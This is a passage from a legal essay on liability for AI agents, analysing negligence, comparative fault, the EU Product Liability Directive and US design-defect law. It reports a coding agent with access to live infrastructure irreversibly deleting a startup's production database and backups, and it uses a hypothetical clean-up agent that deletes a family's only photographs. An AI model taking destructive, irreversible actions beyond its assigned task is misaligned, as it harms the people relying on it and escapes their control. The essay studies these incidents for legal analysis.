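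An omission is careless when the user knows something important that the agent can't find out and doesn't mention it. Most vague instructions are not careless in this way, since no instruction can rule out every bad completion. "Free up space on my laptop" is an ordinary request, and the owner had no particular reason to expect it to endanger the photographs. If the owner had known that some files with meaningless names were the only records of a business, leaving that out would have been much harder to excuse.

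Whether granting broad permissions is careless also depends on what the user knows. A user who gives an agent full access to a company's accounts because it is quicker than choosing the right setting is careless if they understand what full access allows, but less so if the supplier's screen made the broad option look narrow. Herbosch argues that users' responsibility should increase with their capacity to make informed choices, and that developers should therefore tell them about a system's limits. Users can learn what to change from a specific warning, such as that the agent can empty the bin without asking, while a general warning that AI makes mistakes adds little to what they already know.

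Automatic approval is riskier because the user gives up the chance to object. It may be reasonable for edits that version control can reverse, but careless for payments or deletions. Selbst's point about human capacity applies to users who have to approve 50 requests a day. They can't read them all carefully, so a court shouldn't expect the same attention from them as from a user who gets one. A deployer that blames users for approving requests without reading them carefully may have caused that habit by sending too many.

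Businesses will find it harder than private users to excuse such choices. According to A&O Shearman's summary, the taskforce considers a finding against the claimant more likely in commercial settings, for example when a user ignores a supplier's instructions or fails to step in when errors first appear. Professionals who use AI for clients should also understand the system, check that it suits the task and review its output. But users can be expected to step in only when that is possible, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

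A careless claimant used to recover nothing. Under a 1945 statute, English courts now reduce the compensation by the share they consider fair. Most American states also divide the loss, in one of two ways. Under *pure* comparative fault, claimants who were 60% to blame still recover 40%. Under *modified* comparative fault, they recover nothing once their share reaches a threshold, usually 50% or 51%. A few states, including Virginia and Maryland, generally keep the old rule, so even a small share of the blame can defeat the claim. *Carroll Towing* also concerned a claimant's carelessness, because the barge's owner was seeking compensation and could recover less because its bargee was absent.

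### Dividing the PocketOS loss

Railway looks the most exposed to liability of the four parties because it already offered the 48-hour undo period through its dashboard. Abdelwahab explains in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* that the deletion code chose between immediate and delayed deletion according to a single setting, along with details of who had made the request. Rule 407 would limit how PocketOS could use Railway's later decision to extend the delay to the programming interface, but the earlier dashboard feature shows just as well that a delay was practical.

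On 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer had also deleted the wrong volume through the same interface while trying to fix a database. In *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a Railway employee replied that the interface bypassed the 48-hour safeguard and that the documentation described the deletion as permanent. The reply has no exact date, so it may not prove what Railway's staff knew by 24 April, but the documentation suggests that they understood how the interface worked. According to Crane, Railway had also promoted a service for connecting AI agents to its platform the day before the PocketOS deletion, and its chief executive responded to the news by writing that the company had "evals for this". Both make it harder to argue that Railway could not have foreseen agents calling the interface.

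Railway would answer that customers' scripts relied on deletions happening immediately, that its documentation gave a clear warning, and that PocketOS's own token authorised the request. These arguments are fair for an interface that only programmers' scripts use, but weaker once the company invites agents to use it.

The company behind Cursor had the best opportunity to stop the command before it left PocketOS's systems. The command contained the word "volumeDelete" in plain text, so a simple filter could have held it back for approval. A filter for every dangerous command on every hosting service would be much harder to build and would cause false alarms. But Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as advertising guardrails that can stop actions which might destroy a production environment. This suggests the precaution was feasible, and the advertising may have led customers to take fewer precautions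 of their own. Crane doesn't say whether PocketOS had those guardrails switched on or had let the agent run commands without approval, and much would depend on both.

The case against Anthropic is the hardest to prove. PocketOS would need to identify training or testing that a reasonable developer would have done and show that it would probably have prevented the deletion. The agent's written "confession" doesn't help establish either point. The model did generate the decision to delete, and software development was an obvious use for it, so the argument that a general-purpose model has too many possible uses is weak here.

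PocketOS made mistakes as well. It left a powerful token in a file the agent could read. It relied on backups stored in the same volume as the data, although Railway documented that wiping a volume deleted its backups. Its newest recoverable copy elsewhere was three months old. Regular copies to another provider would have cost little compared with the risk. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* faults the company for using the agent against live infrastructure, while Crane says the task was in staging. Both accounts can be true, because the agent was given a staging task but could also access live infrastructure. Crane's best reply is that he didn't know how much the token allowed.

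Railway's slow recovery of the data may be a separate failing. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still had no answer about whether Railway could recover the data. Railway had recovered it by 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). If Railway could have told him about its separate backups on Friday evening and restored them overnight, the rental firms might have had their bookings on Saturday morning. That part of the loss would have little to do with Cursor or Anthropic.

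Suppose a court valued PocketOS's own loss at $100,000 and assigned 45% of the fault to Railway, 25% to Cursor's maker, 5% to Anthropic and 25% to PocketOS. These figures are invented, but their order reflects the evidence about who could easily have taken a precaution and knew why it mattered. PocketOS would recover $75,000 in most states and possibly nothing in Virginia. If a jury considered the token and the missing backups more serious and put PocketOS's share at 55%, it would recover $45,000 under pure comparative fault and nothing under modified comparative fault.

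In England, when several defendants carelessly cause the same damage, each is normally liable to the claimant for the full recoverable amount and can then seek contributions from the others. Mandagere reports that a material contribution to the damage may be enough to establish causation when several careless acts combined and nobody can separate their effects. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) notes that the taskforce expanded on that rule in its final version. But these rules apply to PocketOS's claim only if a court treats its deleted data as damaged property or finds another reason not to apply the rule on pure economic loss. Otherwise, what it recovers from Railway and Cursor's maker depends mainly on the contracts it accepted when it signed up.

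## When is a bad default a defect under EU product liability law?

Under strict product liability, the laptop's owner has to show only that the software was defective and that the defect destroyed the photographs, not that the developer was careless.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) sets product liability rules for the whole single market and replaces a directive from 1985. Member states must write a directive's contents into their own law. The *recitals*, the numbered explanations before the articles, help courts interpret the articles but can't override them.

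### Which software, and from when

Article 4(1) now counts software as a product, which lawyers used to dispute, and under recital 13 it makes no difference whether the program sits on a device or runs in the cloud. Information is not a product, however, and this distinction matters for AI. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice, applying the old directive, considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot's maker could try the same argument about bad advice, but an agent that deletes a folder does damage by running, which is the kind of case recital 13 is meant to cover.

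The new rules cover products that a business first supplies in the EU from 9 December 2026. The original Article 2(1) referred to products supplied "after 9 December", while the old directive covers only those supplied before that date. A product first supplied on 9 December would therefore have fallen under neither. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected this in May by changing the date to 8 December.

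Agents already on the market stay under the old rules unless an update substantially modifies them, which makes them new products in law. Where product safety law sets no threshold of its own, Article 4(18) applies. The update must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and must also create a new hazard, change the nature of an existing one or raise the level of risk. An update that lets a writing assistant delete files probably qualifies, but a new model that writes slightly better emails probably doesn't.

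A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product or puts their own name on it. A deployer that sells another company's agent under its own brand is therefore also a manufacturer, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out. Under Article 8, the company that made the model inside the agent is also liable if a defect in the model made the agent defective. If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, the owner can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. Each liable company can owe the victim the full amount, and the companies can then divide it among themselves.

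The directive exempts open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If a company builds its agent on an open-source model made by volunteers, the volunteers are not liable, but the company is liable for any defect in the model.

### The safety people are entitled to expect

Under Article 7(1), a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires. Under Recital 30, the test concerns safety, not fitness for use, so an agent is not defective merely because it does a poor job, such as booking a six-hour layover. The recital also has the court consider what the public at large is entitled to expect, not what one person expected.

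The second limit rules out one of the four tests from the flight example, the one based on what the particular user would want. Suppose an agent deletes a folder of old downloads that almost anyone would be glad to lose, but the owner treasured them. The owner has lost private data, but the agent probably isn't defective unless it had clear signs that the folder mattered. Irreversible harm counts for more because the defect standard is about safety.

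The word "entitled" also avoids the weakness in Article 8 of UNCITRAL's Model Law, under which users might lose protection as they get used to bad agents. Even if the public comes to expect agents to delete people's files, it is still entitled to better agents.

Article 7(2) requires a court to consider, among other circumstances, how the manufacturer presents the product. A company that advertises its agent with the line "tell it what you need and go to bed" encourages users to give short instructions and leave the agent unsupervised. According to recital 31, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer can't escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect. A line under the text box saying that AI makes mistakes would not excuse the manufacturer of an agent that empties the bin without asking. But presentation can still lower expectations. The public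 may expect less protection from a tool for system administrators with a manual that describes every deletion as permanent than from an assistant for families.

For instruction gaps, the most important factor is *reasonably foreseeable use*. Recital 46 extends it to use that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". Giving an agent a vague instruction easily qualifies, since developers sell agents by promising that people can talk to them normally. The European Commission's first draft referred to foreseeable "use and misuse", according to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*. The final article refers only to use, although recital 31 still includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as misuse caused by a lapse of concentration.

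A user who tells software to "free up space on my laptop" isn't misusing it. The recital on misuse matters more for a user who gets 50 approval requests a day and clicks through them. This inattention is easy to predict, so a developer can't design a confirmation step assuming everyone reads it.

Someone using a knife can see where the blade is going, but the laptop's owner never learned which folder the agent had chosen. That makes the comparison weaker if the developer might argue that the owner asked for space, deleting files creates it, and a knife isn't defective merely because it cuts. Ordinary clean-up programs have long listed files before deleting them or moved them to a bin. People are entitled to expect at least as much protection from a program that needs less supervision.

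Article 7(2)(c) and recital 32 are the closest the directive comes to addressing generated completions. The article concerns software that keeps learning or gains new features after release. Under the recital, people can legitimately expect a design that prevents hazardous behaviour. If a company builds a product that can "develop unexpected behaviour", it therefore still has to answer for the harm that this behaviour does.

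Reading the recital narrowly would help developers little. They could argue that many models don't learn after release, so a strange completion was possible from the first day and the product has not "developed" anything. The wording does fit an agent that keeps notes about its user better, but a dangerous tendency that existed at launch is an ordinary design flaw. The recital also doesn't make developers liable for every surprise, since the behaviour must still fall short of the safety that people may expect. Its main effect is to weaken the argument, which can succeed in negligence, that nobody could have predicted how the product would fail.

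Article 7(2)(d) also makes the reasonably foreseeable effects of other products relevant. For example, a cloud service that copies every change on the laptop to the owner's phone will also copy the deletion. The needs of the product's intended users are relevant too. An agent for blind people may need to give a spoken summary before each deletion, even if most users could do without one.

A court normally judges a product as of the day it went on the market. If the manufacturer keeps control after that, for example because it can still send updates, Article 7(2)(e) moves the date to when that control ends. A developer that runs its agent in the cloud has control throughout, so a court could judge the agent by expectations at the time of the accident. If most competitors have added an undo window by then, the developer can't rely on what was usual at launch. Under Article 7(3), a better product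 or a later update doesn't by itself prove a defect, but a court may consider it along with other evidence.

No article of the Product Liability Directive sets an acceptable failure rate. Suppose an agent destroys irreplaceable files in one clean-up out of 100,000. Every customer has the same version, so the owner of the files can't claim to have received a bad copy, and the version is defective either for everyone or for no one. A court would presumably consider how serious the rare failure is and how easily the developer could have prevented it. If moving files to a thirty-day bin would have saved them at almost no cost, even a failure rate of one in 100,000 is hard to defend. This test resembles the Hand formula, except that the court assesses the product's safety rather than the developer's diligence.

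### Which losses count

Only natural persons (people, not companies) can claim compensation. Article 6(1) also limits claims to three kinds of damage: death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property; and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Recital 24 expressly excludes pure economic loss.

| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
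|---|---|---|
| The laptop's family photographs | Yes | Private data with no other copy |
| PocketOS's bookings database | No | A company's professional data |
| An amateur's online family tree, deleted in the same way as PocketOS's data | Yes | Private data |
| The 24,000 francs in the Davos deal | No | Pure economic loss |
| A photographer's holiday pictures that also appear in her work portfolio | No | Data with some professional use |

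The third row shows that the outcome can depend on who owns the data, since the same token, command and missing delay could give the genealogist a claim and PocketOS nothing. The last row follows from recital 22, which excludes data used for work "even if not exclusively so". Physical property is excluded only if it is used exclusively for work, so if an agent damaged the photographer's laptop, she could claim for it even though she also uses it for her business. The directive doesn't specify whether a court should examine data file by file. A court probably should, because otherwise one invoice stored among ten years of family pictures could defeat the claim for all of them.

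The directive's exclusion of economic loss covers most of what can go wrong when agents shop, book and negotiate. ActuIA contrasts the directive with JPMorgan Chase's October 2026 warning that customers who give an agent their bank login will bear any losses themselves. Someone made clinically ill by a financial loss might have a claim for the illness and its consequences, such as treatment and lost wages, but not for the money the agent spent.

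Even the laptop's owner may not receive much. Under recital 20, losing data is not automatically a material loss if the victim can get it back for free. If there is no other copy, the owner can claim the cost of recovering the data. Suppose a specialist charges €900 and rescues 60% of the photographs. Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) lists the old directive's €500 deductible for property damage among the abolished limits, so the owner can claim the full €900. The other 40% of the photographs have almost no market price, and Article 6(2) leaves compensation for sentimental loss to national law. Germany's Civil Code mostly limits such compensation to injuries to a person's body, health or freedom. A German court could therefore find the agent defective and award only the €900 recovery cost.

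### Proving the defect

Under Article 10(1), the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The evidence is usually on the developer's computers, so Article 9 lets a claimant with a plausible case ask the court to order disclosure. The laptop's owner could ask for the activity log, the developer's written instructions to the model, and any test results on deletions. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. The developer can also ask for evidence from the owner, such as earlier conversations with the agent.

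Article 10 then lets the court presume some facts unless the developer disproves them. The court must presume a defect in three situations:

- The developer doesn't disclose evidence that it had to disclose.
- The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or under ordinary circumstances.

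Recital 46 gives an exploding glass bottle as its example of an obvious malfunction. Deleting the photographs is less clear, because the agent did free up space, which was roughly its task. The owner would answer that no reasonable clean-up deletes the only pictures of someone's children. If the court agrees, this presumption has much the same effect as Ramakrishnan's proposal to let a clear malfunction count as evidence of carelessness.

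If the court disagrees, the owner can turn to Article 10(4). It applies when, even after disclosure, the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving the defect or the causal link, particularly because of technical complexity. The claimant then only has to show that the defect or the link is likely. Under recital 48, a claimant suing over an AI system doesn't have to explain how the system works or why this makes proof difficult.

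Causation should rarely be the main problem in these cases, because the log will usually record which program deleted what. The owner also doesn't need to find out which part of the agent failed, because its manufacturer is liable for defective components it built in, whether the fault lay in the model or in another company's disk-cleaning tool. The developer can rebut any of the presumptions, for instance with a log recording that the owner opened the photo folder, read the warning and confirmed the deletion.

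### Defences

Under the *state-of-the-art defence* in Article 11(1)(e), also known as the development risk defence, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, regardless of what the company knew.

The defence depends on whether the defect was discoverable, so an agent's developer cannot rely on it just because nobody could have predicted the particular act. By late 2026, anyone designing a clean-up agent could have learned from Crane's list of earlier deletions that it might delete the wrong files. Even if nobody knows how to cure that tendency, the developer could still have added a bin for deleted files. The defence is more plausible for a new kind of failure, but a developer with continuing control must still show that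 the defect remained undiscoverable until its control ended.

A manufacturer can usually also escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. Article 11(2) removes this defence when the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. Yang and colleagues found that even a minor update could change how a model guessed at missing requirements. If an update makes an agent more likely to delete things, the developer is liable for that tendency too.

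Under Article 13, a third party's contribution doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim, but the victim's own fault can. If the owner had switched off the confirmation step for deletions, and a court put 20% of the blame on that choice, the €900 would become €720. A court should be slower to reduce the award for a vague instruction. It would be odd to treat such instructions as foreseeable use when deciding whether the agent was defective, and then as carelessness when setting the award.

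Under Article 15, a developer can't use its terms of service to limit or exclude its liability to the victim, and member states can't set financial caps. A clause like the liability cap in OpenAI's terms for users outside Europe would have no effect on a claim under the directive. Such a clause could still apply to a contract claim over an overpriced ticket, which the directive doesn't cover.

### The AI Act

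The AI Act, the EU's main regulation on artificial intelligence, affects product liability claims even though it doesn't compensate victims itself. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court must consider relevant safety requirements when deciding whether a product is defective (Article 7), and breaching a mandatory one can create a presumption of defect (Article 10). Such breaches include leaving out a logging function required by law (Recital 46).

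For now this link is weak. Enforcement of the Act and its new transparency rules began on 2 August 2026, according to *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (EUbusiness, 2026). But an amending package has delayed a core part of the Act, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). The rules most useful to claimants, on logging, human oversight and accuracy, apply to *high-risk* systems, which include software for hiring, credit scoring and policing. An agent that tidies laptops or books flights would not normally count as high-risk, even once those rules take effect.

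The transparency rules cover more products but address a different danger. They generally require providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. A breach of that requirement wouldn't create a presumption in the laptop case, because the requirement isn't meant to prevent data loss. It could matter more in a dispute like Heyneman's, because someone who knows that software is offering 24,000 francs has a reason to ask whether a human has approved the payment. However, the agent doesn't have to disclose under this requirement that it has no such approval.

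Complying with the AI Act is not a defence either. Under Article 11(1)(d), a manufacturer escapes liability only if complying with the law *caused* the defect. It would be hard to find a law that requires an agent to empty the bin.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have covered companies as well as individuals, and damage beyond the three kinds in Article 6.

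The proposal's main rule was that courts would presume a causal link between a defendant's breach and an AI system's output, or its failure to produce one, if the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced it. The claimant would first have had to prove that the defendant breached a duty of care meant to prevent the damage, and that the output or failure caused the damage. For systems outside the high-risk category, the presumption would have applied only if the court found the link excessively difficult to prove. The proposal would also have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems.

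Suppose the car rental firms in the PocketOS case sued Cursor's maker in an EU country and proved that it had carelessly skipped tests of destructive commands. They would still struggle to show that the tests would have changed what the agent did. The presumption would have filled that gap. But the firms would still have had to prove the carelessness, and their compensation would still have depended on national rules on economic loss, which French law compensates much more readily than German law.

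The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc attributes the decision to the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. The Commission's stated reason, in its 2025 work programme, was that it foresaw no agreement on the text.

The argument has since resumed. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a Socialist member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal. In a parliamentary debate in October 2026, his colleague Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in somebody's house. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act.

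Neither comparison is quite right. If an AI system burned down a house, the new product liability rules would already cover it, so the charger comparison supports a law that already exists. The AI Act lets regulators fine a company but doesn't compensate the person whose files are gone. Van Sparrentak has a stronger case for liability during testing and development, because a manufacturer has a defence under Article 11(1)(a) if it never placed the product on the EU market or put it into service there. That defence could leave harm from a laboratory's internal tests outside the directive.

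### National laws

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and many started late. By 17 August, Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had adopted their laws and eight other countries had published bills, according to Inside Privacy, the law firm Covington's blog. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October. As of 4 December, Austria still had only a ministry draft, five days before the new rules were due to start (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

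If a member state implements the directive late, a victim can't enforce it directly against a private company in the meantime. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the victim may be able to claim compensation from the state.

Article 3 forbids member states to give more or less protection than the directive does, apart from listed exceptions, but the national bills still differ. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) and Inside Privacy describe several choices that would affect a claim over an agent. Most of these come from drafts, which parliaments may have changed since the summer.

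| Country | Choice | Effect on a claim over an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | No state-of-the-art defence | The developer is liable even for a defect that nobody could have discovered |
| Finland and Sweden | Article 10(4) without the word "excessive" | The claimant can use the presumption after showing lesser difficulties of proof |
| Denmark | Courts may order a defendant to compile new documents | The developer may have to turn raw logs into a usable record |
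| Finland | Courts may order only existing evidence | The claimant may have to make sense of the raw logs |
| Germany and Slovakia | No special rule letting small software suppliers agree that their customers won't pass on claims | Small suppliers have to rely on ordinary contract law |

Finland may drop the state-of-the-art defence because Article 18 lets countries keep existing rules of this kind. Removing "excessive" is harder to reconcile with Article 3, and a developer that loses a case in Finland or Sweden because of the missing word has an obvious ground of appeal.

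### Criticisms

Businesses complain mainly about vagueness. Faegre Drinker reports that the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests in Brussels, has asked the Commission for guidance on the presumptions in Article 10. At a meeting in March 2026, business leaders and lawyers warned that inconsistent national laws would fragment the single market and increase litigation. The complaint is fair for the terms "excessive difficulties" and "obvious malfunction", since developers can't tell in advance which completions a court will call obvious. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that only court decisions will show when a software error leads to compensation. Still, the central test of defectiveness has been vague since 1985, and manufacturers of all kinds of products have worked under it, whereas a precise list of forbidden defaults would be out of date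 within a year.

During the negotiations, BEUC, the umbrella body for Europe's consumer organisations, argued that the directive should reverse the burden of proof and abolish the state-of-the-art defence. In recital 48, the European Union defends easing the burden without reversing it as a fair division of risk. Reversing it may make little difference for deleted files, because the log and the presumptions already cover most of what the claimant has to prove. It would make more difference for psychological harm, where the victim has to separate the effect of the software from everything else in their life.

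Philipp Hacker, a law professor, criticised both 2022 proposals as half-hearted in *The European AI Liability Directives* (2023). He argued that liability for AI would rest mainly on the disclosure of evidence and some narrow presumptions. The Commission has since withdrawn one of the proposals, which strengthens his criticism for claims based on fault. The criticism is less convincing for claims over private data, where a victim can now win without proving fault.

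The exclusion of professional data is harder to justify. The reason given in Recital 22 is the risk of too many lawsuits. A large company can insure its data and negotiate its contracts, but a plumber who keeps ten years of customer records on the family laptop cannot easily do either. If the agent deletes both the records and the holiday photographs, the plumber can claim for the photographs, which have almost no market price, but not for the records the business depends on.

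## When is a bad default a defect under American product liability law?

American product liability law doesn't exclude professional data as the EU directive does, so a plumber could claim for lost customer records on the same terms as for lost holiday photographs. In most other ways, American law is less favorable to the claimant. Each state has its own law, and the usual reference is the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, which the American Law Institute published in 1998, but some states still follow the institute's 1965 version.

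### Is an agent a product?

Under section 19 of the 1998 Restatement, a product is tangible personal property that a business distributes for use or consumption. Other things, such as electricity, can count if their distribution and use are similar enough, but services can't. Software fits this definition poorly because it is intangible, customers often pay for it by the month, and much of it runs on the developer's computers.

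In *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, Gabison and Xian (2025) point out that software has features of both products and services. They argue that agents become more like services as they become more autonomous, which would make negligence the more natural rule. But however autonomous a clean-up agent is, its developer still supplies the same design to every customer, as a manufacturer does.

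Trial courts have ruled inconsistently on whether apps are products because higher courts have given them little guidance, according to *Are Apps Products?* (Sanchez, 2026). In federal litigation over social media addiction, a judge in California considered each function separately instead of deciding whether a whole app is a product. In November 2023 she found some functions similar enough to physical goods for product claims to proceed. She dismissed the claims under Ohio law because Ohio's statute covers only tangible products.

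Looking at functions separately would help the laptop's owner, since the lack of a recoverable folder is a missing function. A complaint that the agent chose the wrong folder is riskier. In *Bogard v. TikTok* (2025), which the law firm Benesch describes, TikTok had left up some harmful videos that people had reported. The court rejected their product claim because they objected to TikTok's decisions about particular videos, not to how the reporting tool worked. A developer could likewise call the deletion a single bad decision, so the owner should focus on the design that made it permanent.

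The leading case on AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to chatbots on the Character.AI app, died by suicide. She objected both to what the chatbots had written and to design choices, such as not checking users' ages and not letting users exclude indecent content. In May 2025 the court held that the app was a product so far as her claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it.

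At that stage the court had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so it did not decide whether the app was defective. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeal court had reviewed the ruling. The ruling's distinction between design and expression still favours the laptop's owner, because an agent that deletes files has acted, rather than only expressed something as a chatbot does when it gives bad advice about deleting them.

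*Garcia* may also matter to companies that supply models. AI Laws' *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* discusses whether Google could be liable as a component manufacturer. Under section 5 of the Restatement, a component supplier is liable if the component is defective. The supplier can also be liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into a product and the integration made the product defective. Anthropic's liability in the PocketOS case would therefore depend partly on how much it helped build Cursor's agent.

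### The social media verdicts

In Los Angeles, a young woman known as K.G.M. sued several companies over features that she said had addicted her to social media as a child. TikTok and Snap settled, leaving Meta and YouTube as defendants. Her lawyers concentrated on features such as autoplay, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Autoplay is a default because the next video starts unless the viewer stops it. In March 2026 the jury awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. Ten of the twelve jurors sided with her on every question, and the jury assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, Good Morning America (2026) reported. The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July.

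The jurors in K.G.M. had to decide whether YouTube was negligent in its design or operation, and whether it had failed to warn of a danger. The Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube doesn't mention a defect, and the court had already ruled in October 2023 that social media platforms were not products, partly because they are interactive. The verdict is therefore evidence that a jury will blame a company for a harmful feature, but not that the feature is a defect in the strict sense. The Cobb County Courier nevertheless presented it as holding platforms to the same safety obligations as other manufacturers, including strict liability.

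Other cases offer less guidance on product defects. In the same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million, but for violating consumer-protection law, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era of Social Media* (2026). The law firm Hollingsworth LLP (2026) reports that the first trial in the federal litigation was due to start on 15 June 2026, but the case was resolved days earlier.

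The federal judge's 2023 ruling dealt with defaults more directly. The claimants argued that platforms should limit the length of sessions by default, and that they should at least let users limit their own time. She allowed only the second argument. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from liability for publishing what other people post, and a default limit would have made the platforms publish less of it. Section 230 shouldn't protect the developer in the laptop case, because deleting someone's files isn't publishing. The developer of a shopping agent that displays other companies' offers might have a better argument for protection.

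### Three kinds of defect and two design tests

Section 2 of the Restatement covers three kinds of defect. A *manufacturing defect* is a departure from the product's intended design, such as a missing bolt in one car, and the maker is liable even if it took all possible care. A *design defect* affects every unit. A *warning defect* is a lack of reasonable instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk.

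A claimant would prefer to prove a manufacturing defect, because that doesn't require showing that a better design was possible. The laptop's owner might argue that the developer's published policy is the intended design. If that policy prohibits deleting files on a vague request, as OpenAI's does, an agent that does so departs from that design. But every customer has the same model, and a court would probably see the policy as a target for the design rather than the design itself.

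Herbosch notes that courts usually treat harmful AI outputs as design defects, even when flawed training data caused them. He proposes treating poor training data like a manufacturing defect, which would make the developer strictly liable. This would work best where the developer had mislabelled its data or left out something it meant to include. It would be much harder to apply to an agent that learned a bad habit from accurate records of how people use computers.

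States use two main tests for design defects, and California uses both, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. Under the *consumer expectations test*, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The owner has a strong case under this test, since few people expect a clean-up program to destroy their only family photographs. But in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court limited the test to products whose safety ordinary users can judge from everyday experience. The test probably covers a program that deletes photographs from a laptop, but not one that sends a command to a hosting company's programming interface.

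The other test, *risk-utility*, compares a design's risks with its benefits. Under section 2(b) of the Restatement, a design is defective if a *reasonable alternative design* would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks, and omitting that alternative makes the product "not reasonably safe". The claimant normally has to prove both. But in California, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

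Juries in New York weigh several factors, which Chief Judge DiFiore of the state's highest court listed in *Fasolas v. Bobcat of New York, Inc.* (2019). They include the product's usefulness, the likelihood of injury, the availability and price of a safer design, and whether the user could have avoided the injury by being careful. The last factor favours the laptop's owner.

### The recoverable folder

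Suppose the owner proposes an alternative in which the agent moves files to a recoverable folder and keeps them for thirty days. The owner would have to prove the case in roughly these steps.

1. The risk was foreseeable. Earlier reports of agents deleting the wrong files should be enough.
2. The alternative was practical when the developer supplied the agent. Recycle bins have existed for decades. The Restatement's commentary doesn't require a prototype, so an expert could explain how the folder would work.
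3. It would have saved the photographs. If the owner noticed the loss after three days, it would have. If nobody opened the album for six weeks, a thirty-day folder would have been too short.
4. It would have kept the product useful at a reasonable cost.
5. Leaving it out made the agent not reasonably safe overall.

The developer's best argument is that a recoverable folder makes the agent less useful, because files moved there still take up space. The owner therefore needs to propose a more precise design, in which the agent permanently deletes replaceable files such as installers and asks about the rest only if it needs more room. This design requires a rule for sorting files as well as a folder, and an expert would have to show that software can sort them reliably.

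The court should compare the agent's design with the alternative, not weigh the agent's total benefits against its total harm. If the agent does a million clean-ups a year and 40 of them destroy irreplaceable files worth $5,000 on average, the yearly loss is $200,000. An alternative that saves the files in 30 of those cases prevents $150,000 of that loss. If it costs $40,000 a year to maintain and adds a minute to one clean-up in twenty, which users value at 50 cents each time, its total yearly cost is $65,000, so it is worth having. If the agent also saves users $2 million worth of time, they would keep almost all of that benefit under the alternative, so it gives little reason to prefer the original design. This calculation resembles the Hand formula from negligence law.

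A safer design can also create new dangers, which the court has to consider. Somebody who asks an agent to remove tax records before selling a laptop would not want the next owner to find them in a hidden folder. The folder should therefore be visible, and the user should be able to empty it.

### A different setting, question or model

Section 2(b) does not limit the alternative design to one kind of change. The owner could propose a new setting, a confirmation step or a differently trained model, but each would need different evidence.

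| Alternative | What the owner would have to prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Keep deleted files for thirty days | The owner would have noticed the loss in time | Held files still take up space |
| Ask before permanent deletion | The owner would have read the question and refused | Users who get many requests stop reading them |
| Train the model differently | A known method would have made such deletions rarer without making the agent much worse | The evidence requires access to the model and costly experiments |

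A defect in a setting is the easiest to prove because the setting works the same way every time. An expert can install the software, repeat the deletion and recover the files.

The wording of a confirmation step matters. An owner who wanted space might have said yes to "Delete 35 GB of data?" but probably not to "Permanently delete 9,400 family photographs?" The owner should propose the second question as the alternative design, and explain which less important questions the agent should drop so that people still read this one.

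A changed model is the hardest alternative to prove. Suppose an expert retrains the model and runs the same request 200 times. The retrained version deletes the photographs in 4 runs rather than 30 but refuses to delete anything in 50, so it is safer but much worse at its job. The owner would also have to show that the retrained model would have behaved well in this case, when even the original spared the photographs in most runs. A safer model that the developer was already selling at the time would be much better evidence. Rule 407 would usually exclude evidence of a model released after the accident, because the rule covers design defects as well as negligence.

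These difficulties give claimants reason to focus on the software around the model. Developers may then improve their safeguards but have little reason to train models that need them less. They would have more reason to do so where courts use the consumer expectations test, because claimants there don't have to propose an alternative design.

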